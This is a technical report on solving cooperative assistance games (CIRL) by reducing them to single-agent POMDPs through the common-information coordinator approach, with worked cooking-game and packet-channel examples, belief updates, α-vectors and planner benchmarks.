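# Solving Assistance Games as POMDPs: The Reduction and the Exact and Approximate Algorithms

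## Assistance games, POMDPs and the terms used

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together towards a goal that only the person knows. The two players, by convention a human and a robot, share one reward function, which the human knows from the start and the robot has to infer from what the human does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition, and many papers still call the game by that title or its initials, CIRL.

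Plain inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a record of someone's behaviour. It assumes that the person acts as an expert would with no robot around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that an expert efficiently making a cup of coffee is a poor teacher of coffee-making. Someone who wants the robot to learn will explain the steps, show where the spare supplies are and let the robot try, while the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. A model with a passive observer cannot represent these interactions, but a game in which both players act, and both gain when the robot learns, can. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, also has a helper that infers a goal, but it treats the human as part of the environment. In an assistance game the human is a second decision-maker, which causes much of the difficulty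 of computing good behaviour.

### The rules, with a cooking example

In an example assistance game from Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues' *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a human and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). The robot does not know which, and the human cannot announce it. This restriction represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. At every step, each player adds one unit of any ingredient or nothing. Both earn 1 if they make the dish the human wanted and 0 otherwise. Since both recipes need bread and meat, the robot may learn very little from a sensible first move by the human.

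Formally, an assistance game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the world states, which both players see | how much of each ingredient is on the counter |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the robot | bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, for each |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | the probability of the next state, given the state and both actions | the counter gains whatever the two players add |
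| Θ | the possible reward parameters θ | {sandwich, soup} |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the shared reward, which depends on θ | 1 for completing the dish that θ names, otherwise 0 |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | the prior over starting states and reward parameters | an empty counter, and even odds on the two dishes |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 1 in the worked examples below |

The reward parameter θ is hidden and never changes during play. The set of its possible values, Θ, may be a short list of dishes or far larger. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes most earlier work as using around ten reward parameters or fewer, and it works with a set of about 10⁴⁰⁰.

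The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not, but both know P₀. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the reward, and T produces the next state. The robot's policy takes only states and actions as input, so the robot cannot infer θ from its rewards.

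Some papers change the order of moves. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human acts first in each step, and the robot sees her action before choosing its own. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) allows either player to go first and also gives the two players separate observations of the world, a much bigger change than reordering the moves. Unless stated otherwise, this report uses the rules of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

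A policy tells a player what to do in every situation that player can distinguish. In general it may use everything the player has seen so far. The human's policy πᴴ maps the history of states and actions, together with θ, to an action; the robot's policy πᴿ maps the same history, without θ, to an action. A pair (πᴴ, πᴿ) is a joint policy, and its value is the discounted reward it collects on average:

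J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

A joint policy is optimal if no other pair of policies has a higher J. J averages over θ and chance events in the world, so an optimal pair may do badly for an unlikely θ in order to do well for the likely ones. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such a pair represents the best the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. A real person has made no such agreement with the robot, so the researchers treat computing the best pair and getting two independent players to follow it as separate problems.

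### Planning when part of the state is hidden

The robot's half of the problem resembles a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which planning researchers have studied for decades. In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), a single agent sees the state of the world, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. In a POMDP, the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. A POMDP has states x, actions a, observations z, transition and observation probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor.

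The cooking game becomes a POMDP for the robot once the human's behaviour is fixed. Malik and colleagues fix it by having her choose based only on her recipe and the contents of the counter, without considering what the robot has done or will do. This makes her part of the robot's environment. The state x is the pair (counter, recipe), and the observation z is the ingredient she adds. The robot sees the counter but not the recipe.

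An agent that cannot see the state should keep a belief b, a probability distribution over states. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain why it is not enough to act on only the latest observation or the most probable state. An agent that ignores its own uncertainty has no reason to seek information, for example by stopping to ask for directions. The belief is a sufficient statistic for the past, meaning that the full record of actions and observations adds nothing to it that would help the agent predict the future or choose better. A POMDP policy can therefore map beliefs to actions, without storing the growing history.

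After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(x′) = Σₓ P(x′, z | x, a) b(x) / P(z | b, a)

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching x′ while observing z. The denominator is the overall probability of observing z, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to 1.

In the cooking game the counter is in plain view, so only the belief about the recipe needs updating. Suppose the human picks at random, with equal odds, among the ingredients that her recipe still lacks. On an empty counter that means meat or bread if she wants a sandwich, and any of the three if she wants soup, which is how Malik and colleagues describe the first move of a human who acts as if she were alone. The robot starts at even odds. It adds bread, and in the same step she adds meat. A sandwich-lover does that with probability 1/2 and a soup-lover with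 probability 1/3, so

b′(sandwich) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = (1/4) / (5/12) = 3/5.

The robot's belief has risen from 50% to 60%. The arithmetic would be the same if she had added bread. If she had added tomatoes, the robot would be certain that she wanted soup, because she never adds tomatoes to a sandwich.

The numbers 1/2 and 1/3 came from the human's policy. If she had chosen meat only for soup and started with bread for a sandwich, the same action would have made the robot certain that she wanted soup. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the robot's belief after an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. That policy is part of the problem statement in a POMDP, but in an assistance game it has to be found.

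### Conditional plans, α-vectors and value iteration

With a fixed number of steps left, the robot chooses among conditional plans. A conditional plan σ specifies an action a to take now and, for each observation z that might follow, a further plan v(z) to carry out next. Kaelbling and colleagues draw it as a tree and call it a policy tree. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the cooking robot prepares meat first, then prepares more bread if the human prepared bread, more tomatoes if she prepared tomatoes, and nothing if she prepared meat.

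What a plan earns depends on the true state. Its α-vector is simply the list of those earnings, one number for each state, and a recursion known as the Bellman update computes them from the α-vectors of the shorter plans inside it:

α_σ(x) = R(x, a) + γ Σ_{x′, z} P(x′, z | x, a) α_{v(z)}(x′)

The value of a plan is the immediate reward of its first action plus the discounted value of whichever plan comes next, averaged over the possible next states and observations.

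A cooking game with the same human as before lasts two steps and gives a reward only for exact quantities. The solution starts from the last step. If the counter then holds one bread and one meat, the human will add bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. A robot that adds nothing completes the sandwich but leaves the soup one tomato short, so the α-vector of "nothing", written as (sandwich, soup), is (1, 0). The α-vector is (0, 1) for "tomatoes" and (0, 0) for bread or meat. At a belief of 3/5 that she wants a sandwich, the robot should add nothing, which succeeds 60% of the time.

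Starting again from the empty counter, plans σ₁ and σ₂ both add bread first. If the human's first ingredient is bread, both plans then add nothing, and if it is tomatoes, both add meat. They differ only if the human starts with meat, in which case σ₁ adds nothing and σ₂ adds tomatoes.

If she wants a sandwich, σ₁ always works, because the robot supplies one bread and she supplies the rest. σ₂ fails when she opens with meat, which is half the time. If she wants soup, both plans fail when she opens with bread, because the counter then has one bread too many. When she opens with tomatoes, the soup still needs meat and a second tomato. Under both plans the robot adds the meat, and she adds the tomato half the time, which contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 to each plan's value. When she opens with meat, σ₁ fails and σ₂ succeeds, which adds 1/3 to the value of σ₂. The α-vectors are therefore (1, 1/6)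 for σ₁ and (1/2, 1/2) for σ₂.

The robot does not know the state, so it weights these numbers by its belief: V_σ(b) = Σₓ b(x) α_σ(x). If p is the probability of a sandwich, σ₁ is worth p + (1 − p)/6 and σ₂ is worth 1/2 for every p. Both values are straight lines in p, and they cross at p = 2/5. The robot should follow σ₁ when p is above 2/5 and σ₂ when p is below it. At p = 1/2, for example, σ₁ is better because it is worth 7/12 and σ₂ is worth only 1/2.

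The same picture holds for every POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations and a finite horizon. Any one plan has a value that is linear in the belief, because an expectation is linear in the probabilities. The agent picks whichever plan is best at its current belief, so the optimal value function is the maximum over a finite set of linear functions:

V(b) = max_σ Σₓ b(x) α_σ(x)

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) credits this result to Smallwood and Sondik in 1973. A maximum of straight lines is convex, so the function sags between the corners, where the agent is certain of the recipe. At even odds, a robot that learned the recipe before its first move would earn 1 on sandwiches and 1/2 on soups, or 3/4 on average. A robot that is unsure of the recipe earns 7/12 on average, so knowing it in advance would be worth 1/6.

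Value iteration builds the function backwards from the horizon. It first finds the best value with one step to go, then with two, and so on, each time using

Vₜ(b) = maxₐ [ Σₓ b(x) R(x, a) + γ Σ_z P(z | b, a) Vₜ₋₁(b′) ],

where b′ is the belief after a and z. There are infinitely many beliefs, and Bayes' rule involves a division, so it is not obvious that the result should still consist of straight lines. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, point to the cancellation that makes it work. The new belief has P(z | b, a) in its denominator, and the formula multiplies the future value by the same P(z | b, a). What remains inside the maximum is linear in b for each choice of next plan. An algorithm can therefore ignore individual beliefs and work on the finite set of α-vectors, combining every action with every way of assigning an old plan to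 each observation.

The set of plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. With four robot actions and four possible human actions, the cooking game has 4 one-step plans, 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 two-step plans, and about 4.4 trillion three-step plans. Most of them are useless. For example, adding bread and then tomatoes regardless of what the human does earns (0, 1/2), and σ₂ does at least as well in both states. A plan is also useless if at every belief some other plan does at least as well, even if no single plan does so at all beliefs. After each round, value iteration uses a small linear program to check whether each plan is best at any belief, removes those that aren't, and builds the next round's plans only from the rest. If the problem has no fixed horizon and γ is below 1, the algorithm stops when another round barely changes the values.

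### Two players who know different things

Fixing the human's behaviour made all of this possible, but it removed the human as a player. The general model that keeps both players is the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) defines it as a POMDP with several agents. The next state and the reward depend on everyone's actions, and all agents share the reward. After each step, every agent receives its own observation. A local policy maps one agent's observation history to its next action, and a joint policy consists of one local policy per agent. A single planner with access to the whole model may compute the joint policy in advance, but during play each agent must choose its actions using only its own observation history.

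A single agent can compress its history into a belief about the state. In a Dec-POMDP, this loses information the agent needs, because its partner's next action depends on what the partner has seen, and the agent's own history is evidence about that. For example, two cooks in separate kitchens might receive equally reliable reports about what was ordered, where the first report usually reaches both cooks and the second usually reaches only one. A cook who hears "soup" and then "sandwich" will think the two equally likely, and would think the same after hearing them the other way round. But the cook should expect a partner who is making soup in the first case and a sandwich in the second, and so should act differently even though the belief about what was ordered is the same.

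To repair this, each agent could also be given a belief about its partner, but the partner is modelling the agent in turn. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) describes such a belief as a distribution over both states and the other agents' policies, and notes that only a joint policy then has a value. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, observe that this mutual modelling leads to an infinite recursion of beliefs about beliefs. They trace the coordination problem to the lack of any common signal on which the agents could condition their actions. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the general problem in the worst case.

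An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP whose state is the pair (s, θ). The human observes both s and θ, the robot observes only s, and each sees the other's actions. This Dec-POMDP is unusual because the human sees everything the robot sees, and the human's only private information is θ, which never changes. Both know the prior, so either can compute the robot's belief if they know the human's policy.

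The robot needs the human's policy to interpret her actions, and the human needs the robot's policy to know whether an informative action is worth the reward it gives up. Adding tomatoes early, for example, is a good signal only if the robot will respond to it. A policy is a best response if no other policy does better with the same partner. In an optimal pair, each policy is a best response to the other, but this can also be true of a suboptimal pair, such as a robot that ignores signals and a human who doesn't send them. The problem is therefore to find the joint policy with the highest J among all pairs of policies over all possible histories. It remains to be shown whether a planner can do that without searching through the histories one by one.

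## How a coordinator turns a team problem into a single-agent problem

A planner can avoid much of that search if the players have some information in common. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed the common-information approach in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) for engineering problems such as sensor networks and smart grids, where several controllers act on different information towards one goal. The approach replaces the team with one imaginary planner, the coordinator, who sees only what all the players know and tells each player how to act on whatever else that player knows. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP, and an optimal solution to it is also optimal for the team.

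### A team that acts only once

In the smallest example from Nayyar and colleagues, two players each make one decision. Both see a common signal Y*, and each also sees a private signal, Y¹ or Y². The signals carry information about a hidden state X. Player i chooses an action Uⁱ based on its two signals, and the team's loss depends on X and both actions. Every variable is binary.

A strategy lists an action for each of the four combinations of signals a player might see, so each player has 2⁴ = 16 strategies. Brute force computes the expected cost of all 16 × 16 = 256 pairs.

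The coordinator sees only Y*, then gives each player a prescription that maps the player's private signal to an action. There are four possible prescriptions: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy the signal, or do the opposite of the signal. This makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The coordinator compares the 16 pairs separately for Y* = 0 and Y* = 1, or 32 in all.

The two cases separate because the expected cost is a sum:

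J = P(Y* = 0) E[cost | Y* = 0] + P(Y* = 1) E[cost | Y* = 1]

The prescriptions for Y* = 0 affect only the first term, and those for Y* = 1 affect only the second. The problem doesn't separate this way when signals are private. Player 2 does not know whether Y¹ is 0 or 1 and has to act the same way in both cases, so player 1's best action in one case depends on its action in the other.

The saving grows quickly with the amount of common information. If Y* had ten possible values, brute force would compare 16¹⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) pairs of strategies, while the coordinator would compare 160 pairs of prescriptions.

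### Shared and private memory

Most teams act more than once and learn as they go. In the general model, the world has a state Xₜ at time t, and player i has three kinds of data:

- a new private observation Yⁱₜ;
- a local memory Mⁱₜ, which holds some of its own past observations and actions;
- a shared memory Cₜ, which every player can read.

A control law gⁱₜ turns these data into an action, Uⁱₜ = gⁱₜ(Yⁱₜ, Mⁱₜ, Cₜ). After acting, the player posts a part Zⁱₜ of its private data to the shared memory and keeps some or all of the rest. A fixed protocol determines what it posts and keeps. Nothing leaves the shared memory, so Cₜ₊₁ consists of Cₜ and the new posts.

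Nayyar and colleagues call this arrangement partial history sharing. It covers teams that share everything after a delay or at regular intervals, teams that see only each other's actions, and teams that share nothing.

In an example from *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013), two devices send packets over one channel. Each device can store one packet, and new packets arrive at random, independently at the two devices. A transmission succeeds if the other device is silent and the channel is idle. The team's reward is r for every success minus c for every attempt. Each device observes its own buffer. Both observe who transmitted in the previous step and, if anyone did, whether the channel was busy. Mahajan and Mannan show that the team can do just as well when each device ignores its past buffer contents, so the only private information a device needs is whether it has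 a packet now.

A device with an empty buffer cannot transmit, so the coordinator only has to prescribe whether each device should send a packet if it has one.

Mahajan and Mannan also explain why the coordinator must choose prescriptions rather than actions. For one calculation to produce everyone's strategy, every player must be able to carry it out, so it can depend only on common information. But a player whose action depended only on common information would ignore its private information. The calculation must therefore produce a function for each player, which the player applies to its private information.

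### The coordinator's POMDP

The coordinator's problem has all the parts of a POMDP:

| Part of a POMDP | For the coordinator | With the two devices |
|---|---|---|
| hidden state | Xₜ and all the players' private data | the channel and the two buffers |
| action | one prescription for each player | "send if you have a packet" or "stay silent", for each device |
| observation | the new entries in the shared memory | who transmitted and, if anyone did, whether the channel was busy |
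| reward | what the team earns by following the prescriptions | r for a success, minus c for each attempt |

The coordinator's hidden state includes the players' private data, so the next state and observation depend only on the current state and action, as a POMDP requires. The private data and the prescriptions determine the players' actions, which together with Xₜ determine the probabilities of everything that follows.

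The coordinator's belief π is a probability distribution over Xₜ and all the private data, given the shared memory and the past prescriptions. The coordinator updates π by Bayes' rule. It rules out any private data that would have produced different entries in the shared memory under the prescriptions it gave, rescales the remaining probabilities, and moves them forward one time step.

Suppose a packet arrives at each device with probability 0.3 per step, and device 1's buffer was empty one step ago. The coordinator then assigns probability 0.3 to device 1 having a packet. If the coordinator tells the device to stay silent, it learns nothing from the silence, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after the next possible arrival. If it tells the device to send any packet it has and the device stays silent, the buffer must have been empty, so the probability is 0.3 again after the next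 possible arrival. If the device sends and the transmission fails, the packet is still in the buffer and the probability becomes 1.

The same silence leads to a belief of 0.51 or 0.3, depending on what the device would have done with a packet. The belief therefore depends on the partner's whole policy, but the coordinator can still compute it because it chose the relevant part of that policy. That part is the prescription, which is the coordinator's own last action, and a POMDP's belief update takes the last action as given.

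With T steps in total, the coordinator can work backwards from the last step, as in any POMDP. Nayyar and colleagues minimise costs, but in terms of rewards their recursion is

Vₜ(π) = max_Γ { E[R(Xₜ, Uₜ) | π, Γ] + Σ_z P(z | π, Γ) Vₜ₊₁(π′) },

where Γ contains one prescription for each player, Uₜ contains the actions that result, and π′ is the belief after the new shared entries z. α-vectors can represent this value function too. If the team plays forever with discounted rewards and the private memories do not keep growing, a single rule from beliefs to prescriptions is optimal at every step.

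Mahajan and Mannan solved the two-device problem numerically for several transmission costs. They set the reward for a success to 1, the arrival probability to 0.3 and the discount factor to 0.9, and the channel keeps its state, idle or busy, from one step to the next with probability 0.75. At a cost of 0.3 per attempt, both devices should stay silent immediately after a transmission finds the channel busy. Otherwise, the device more likely to have a packet should send if it has one, and the other should stay silent. At a cost of 0.1, the best plan sometimes lets both send when one of them probably has no packet, because the lower cost makes a collision worth risking.

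### Why the coordinator's best plan is the team's best

Nayyar and colleagues prove that every strategy for the team corresponds to a plan for the coordinator that earns the same, and vice versa.

Substituting the contents of the shared memory into each control law, while leaving the private data open, turns a team strategy into a coordinator's plan. Each control law becomes a map from private data to actions, called a prescription. Mahajan and Mannan compare this to fixing one variable of an ordinary function. If f(x, y) = x² + xy + y², setting x = 2 leaves y² + 2y + 4, a function of y alone.

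Conversely, each player can compute the coordinator's prescriptions itself. The first prescriptions depend only on the shared memory at the start. The second depend on the shared memory at time 2 and on the first prescriptions, and so on. All the players can read the shared memory, and nothing is ever deleted from it, so they all compute the same prescriptions. Each player then applies its own prescription to its private data.

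The two versions earn the same average reward. If the outcome of every chance event is fixed in advance, including the starting state and all later random disturbances, the players begin with the same observations in both versions and therefore take the same first actions. Those actions lead to the same next state and the same memories, so the second actions also match, and so on to the end. The rewards are therefore equal for every possible set of chance outcomes, and so are their averages. It follows that no team strategy can earn more than the coordinator's best plan, because the coordinator has a corresponding plan that earns the same as the team strategy.

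Every player has the information to do the coordinator's calculations, so nobody has to act as the coordinator during play. Mahajan and Mannan call the coordinator fictitious for this reason. But the players need to agree on the plan beforehand, including which prescriptions to use when several are equally good.

The proof also works only if the shared memory is permanent. If old entries could disappear, the coordinator would forget its own observations, and its belief update would fail. Nayyar and colleagues also require that what a player keeps in its local memory not depend on the shared memory. Otherwise the hidden state would have to include the whole shared memory, which grows at every step.

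### Two older approaches

The person-by-person approach fixes the strategies of all players but one and finds that player's best response, which is a single-agent problem. It then does the same for the next player, and continues until no player can improve the result alone. The result may be far from optimal. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. They earn 1 if both choose 0, 1,000 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both start at 0, neither gains by switching alone, so the procedure stops there. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number increases the loss, which has no upper limit. A coordinator compares pairs of choices, so it finds the better one.

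The approach can still simplify a problem. If a player never needs some piece of information to choose a best response, whatever strategies the others use, that player can safely ignore it. Mahajan and Mannan used this argument to remove the past contents of the buffers before they introduced the coordinator.

Nayyar and colleagues show that the players lose nothing if they all replace the whole shared memory with the belief π together. Person-by-person reasoning cannot establish this, because if player 2's actions depend on details of the shared memory that π leaves out, player 1 may need those details to predict player 2.

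The designer looks for the best strategy for the whole team but sees nothing during play, so the designer must choose complete control laws in advance, one step at a time, and each law has to cover every possible content of the shared memory. The coordinator chooses only the part of each law that applies to what the shared memory actually contains. If all the players see the same observations and nothing else, the coordinator's belief is just the probability of each state given those observations, as in an ordinary POMDP, whereas the designer needs a joint distribution over states and entire observation histories.

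### The number of prescriptions

The coordinator's problem has one decision-maker, but it may have an enormous number of actions. If player i has |Uⁱ| actions and its private data can take |Mⁱ| values, it has |Uⁱ| to the power |Mⁱ| prescriptions. The coordinator chooses one for each player, so the total number of combinations is the product

|U¹|^|M¹| × |U²|^|M²| × … × |Uⁿ|^|Mⁿ|.

Each additional private value multiplies the number of prescriptions a player has by the player's number of actions. *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach* (Tang, Nayyar and Jain, 2023) illustrates this growth with DecTiger, a standard test problem. Two players face closed doors, one of which hides a tiger. In each step, a player either opens a door or listens, which gives unreliable information about where the tiger is. In the paper's version, the players share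 their actions and observations after a one-step delay.

With two doors, a player has three actions and two possible observations. Its private information is its latest action and observation, which gives six possibilities, plus a seventh for the start of the game, when it has neither. Each player therefore has 3⁷ = 2,187 prescriptions, and the coordinator chooses among 3¹⁴ pairs, or about 4.8 million. With three doors, there are 4²⁶ pairs, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵.

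The size of the problem therefore depends on how much private information the players have. If they share everything, a prescription is just an action, and the team faces an ordinary POMDP. The robot in an assistance game has no private information, so its prescription is also just an action.

### Occupancy states and public beliefs

At the other extreme, the players share no information, so the coordinator observes nothing during play. It can still predict the likely course of the game because it knows the prescriptions. Dec-POMDP researchers call its belief in this case an occupancy state. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) credits the concept to Dibangoye and colleagues in 2016. A more limited version appears in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012), for teams in which each player's local state and observations evolve independently of the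 others'. In these teams, a player's best action depends only on its current local state, so the planner can track a distribution over world states and ignore histories.

In general, an occupancy state μ is a distribution over the hidden state x and the joint history h, which contains everything all the players have done and observed. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024), a paper on games between two opponents, gives its update. In this report's notation, it is

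μ′(x′, (h, a, z)) = d(a | h) Σₓ μ(x, h) P(x′, z | x, a),

where a is the joint action, z is the joint observation and d(a | h) is the probability that the players' current decision rules, or prescriptions, choose a after history h. Unlike Bayes' rule, this update has no division, because the planner receives no observation and has nothing to rule out. Given the decision rules, the next occupancy state is certain. The planning problem is therefore an MDP whose states are probability distributions. Those distributions get larger with every step, because the number of possible joint histories grows exponentially.

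Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019), in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, point out that this is the common-information approach with an empty shared memory and all information held in local memories. They say the same of the "non-observable MDP" that Oliehoek and Amato proposed in 2014. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023) adds public information back by using an occupancy state that also conditions on the observations everyone receives. This occupancy state is therefore very close to the coordinator's belief.

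The occupancy state can be much smaller when players share more information. According to *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs*, it reduces to a single state if the players see everything. The occupancy state becomes an ordinary belief over states if all actions and observations are public, or if only one side lacks full observation.

In multi-agent learning, a belief based on what everyone knows is called a public belief. The Bayesian Action Decoder (Foerster et al., 2019) uses a public belief with neural networks that learn which prescriptions to choose. Tang and colleagues cite it as an example of the common-information approach producing results through machine learning, but say the approach still lacked efficient planning algorithms.

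### Planners for the coordinator's problem

Zhang and colleagues adapted a single-agent planner that builds a search tree from simulated games. Each branch of their tree alternates between a set of prescriptions and the new entries in the shared memory. The planner samples a hidden state and private memories from the current belief, simulates a game from them, and uses the result to improve its value estimates for the prescriptions it tried. It needs a simulator of the problem but not a table of probabilities.

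Each player builds its own copy of the tree. The players agree on a random seed beforehand, so they draw the same samples and choose the same prescriptions without communicating. If the belief is correct, the estimated values converge to the true values as the number of simulations grows.

Zhang and colleagues tested the planner on two defenders protecting a small computer network. Each defender has two actions and four possible private memories, so there are 2⁴ × 2⁴ = 256 pairs of prescriptions. Costs fell as the number of simulations increased. The test provides little evidence about larger problems, because the planner creates a branch for every pair of prescriptions whenever it expands a new point in the tree.

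Tang and colleagues avoid listing all the pairs of prescriptions by splitting each time step into stages. In their planner, coordinator's heuristic search value iteration (CHSVI), the coordinator chooses player 1's prescription, then player 2's, and then the environment moves to its next state. The split doesn't change the game, because the players still act without seeing each other's choices.

It does make the prescriptions easier to choose. Suppose the planner is choosing for one player and has fixed the α-vector that gives the value of what comes next. Each private memory m then contributes its own separate term to the total, so the planner can choose the best action for each m independently:

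Γⁱ(m) = the action a that maximises Σ b(s) α(s, a), summed over the states s in which player i's private memory is m.

In two-door DecTiger, this means comparing three actions for each of seven memories, or 21 values per α-vector, instead of 2,187 prescriptions. The terms would not separate if the planner chose for both players at once, because the value of one player's action would depend on the other's prescription.

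CHSVI keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value and works to narrow the gap between them. The shortcut makes the lower bound faster to compute. Computing the upper bound requires solving bilinear programs, optimisation problems that are hard in general but that specialised software can often solve. Tang and colleagues stopped each run when the gap fell below 0.01 or after 24 hours. In their second test problem, MultiCast, two devices with larger buffers share a channel and are penalised for delays and lost packets.

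| Problem | Pairs of prescriptions | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecTiger, 2 doors, discount 0.9 | 3¹⁴ | 32.770 | 32.779 | 56 |
| DecTiger, 2 doors, discount 0.99 | 3¹⁴ | 388.404 | 388.413 | 2,081 |
| DecTiger, 3 doors, discount 0.9 | 4²⁶ | 6.714 | 6.724 | 63,781 |
| DecTiger, 3 doors, discount 0.99 | 4²⁶ | 76.255 | 222.253 | 86,483 |
| MultiCast, buffer size 8 | 2¹⁸ | −4.855 | −4.845 | 346 |
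| MultiCast, buffer size 16 | 2³⁴ | −10.065 | −10.040 | 86,423 |

A standard POMDP solver needed more than an hour just to initialise on a smaller MultiCast problem with 2¹² pairs, so the specialised method clearly helps. Tang and colleagues believe these are the first provably near-optimal solutions to infinite-horizon team problems that have no analytical solution. However, the hardest DecTiger problem still had a very large gap between its bounds after a day. They suspect the method had already found a near-optimal policy, but the bounds do not prove this.

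*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* also uses occupancy states to plan for one player at a time, and proves that the solution is still optimal. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) applies the idea to teams whose members form a chain, each knowing everything the previous one knows. The value of one player's action is then the value of the next player's best action, averaged over what the next player might know. The planner can choose each player's action using a smaller "nested" occupancy state instead of all the data the planner has, again without losing optimality. An assistance game is a chain of two players, with the robot first and the better-informed human second.

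## The reduction of an assistance game to a POMDP

Because θ is the only private information in an assistance game, the coordinator's problem is far smaller than for most teams. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every assistance game with states S and reward parameters Θ, there is a single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For every joint policy of the game, some policy in this POMDP earns the same discounted reward.

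This wording requires only that every joint policy have a matching policy in the POMDP. A POMDP whose planner could see θ would also meet this requirement, but the robot cannot see θ, so it could not carry out that POMDP's best policy. To compute an optimal joint policy, a planner also needs the human and the robot to be able to carry out any policy the POMDP allows. The coordinator's POMDP meets both requirements.

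### The parts of the POMDP

The coordinator sees exactly what the robot sees. At each step it chooses an action aᴿ for the robot and a prescription δ for the human, which assigns an action δ(θ) to every θ she might have. The other parts follow from the rules of the game:

| Part of the POMDP | In an assistance game | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| hidden state | (s, θ) | the counter and the recipe |
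| action | (δ, aᴿ) | an ingredient for the human under each recipe, and one for the robot |
| observation | (s′, aᴴ) | the new counter and what the human added |
| transition | s′ has probability T(s′ \| s, δ(θ), aᴿ), and θ stays the same | the counter gains both ingredients |
| reward | R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) | 1 for completing the right dish |
| initial belief | P₀ | an empty counter and even odds |

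There are |S| × |Θ| pairs (s, θ), as the theorem requires. The coordinator can see s, so only θ is hidden, and Malik and colleagues list just the human's action as the observation. Like the robot, the coordinator receives the reward without observing it.

In the cooking game, the human has four possible actions for each of two recipes, which gives 4² = 16 prescriptions. With four robot actions, the coordinator has 64 actions. In one that Malik and colleagues give as an example, the human adds bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and the robot adds bread. This is an optimal first move in the two-step version of the game. The robot can then add meat, while the human adds nothing to a sandwich or more tomatoes to a soup. Whichever dish she wants comes out right, so the plan earns 1 on average. With a human who picked at random among the ingredients she still needed,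 the robot could earn at most 7/12 on average.

An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the theorem, asked for a formal definition of this POMDP and pointed out that the paper and its supplement described the states differently. The published paper still describes the hidden state as (s, θ) next to the theorem and later as (s, θ) together with the robot's belief. The two descriptions are compatible because the coordinator can calculate the belief from its own observations, so including it adds no uncertainty. But only the first gives |S| × |Θ| states. *EA : Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a student project by Drieux, Goldszal and Rabasse that reimplemented the paper, writes out the tuple with (s, θ) as the state and the same transition rule as in the table.

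### Proof that the best values are equal

The proof applies the general argument for teams to the human and the robot. Let hₜ be the public history at time t, which consists of all the states up to sₜ and all the actions before it. A joint policy (πᴴ, πᴿ) becomes a policy for the coordinator in one step. After the history hₜ, the coordinator gives the robot the action πᴿ(hₜ) and gives the human the prescription

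δₜ(θ) = πᴴ(hₜ, θ) for every θ in Θ.

Conversely, suppose the coordinator's policy assigns a pair (δₜ, aᴿₜ) to every public history hₜ. Both players see hₜ, so the robot can work out aᴿₜ, and the human can work out δₜ and look up the action for her own θ.

The two versions yield the same reward, as they do for any team, because the players take the same actions and reach the same states when θ and the chance events are the same.

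The game and the POMDP thus have the same achievable values, and so the same optimal value. A planner can solve the POMDP and get an optimal joint policy for the game from the solution.

### Why there are so few hidden states

The coordinator's hidden state includes the players' private data, which in a general team can grow with every step. In an assistance game, the human makes only one private observation, before play begins, and everything else that might influence her is in the public history. In the cooking game, she has one of two recipes in mind, and there are still only two possibilities after ten steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as an exponential decrease in complexity compared with a general Dec-POMDP, but they warn that the reduced problem may still be very hard, partly because prescriptions make the set of actions so large.

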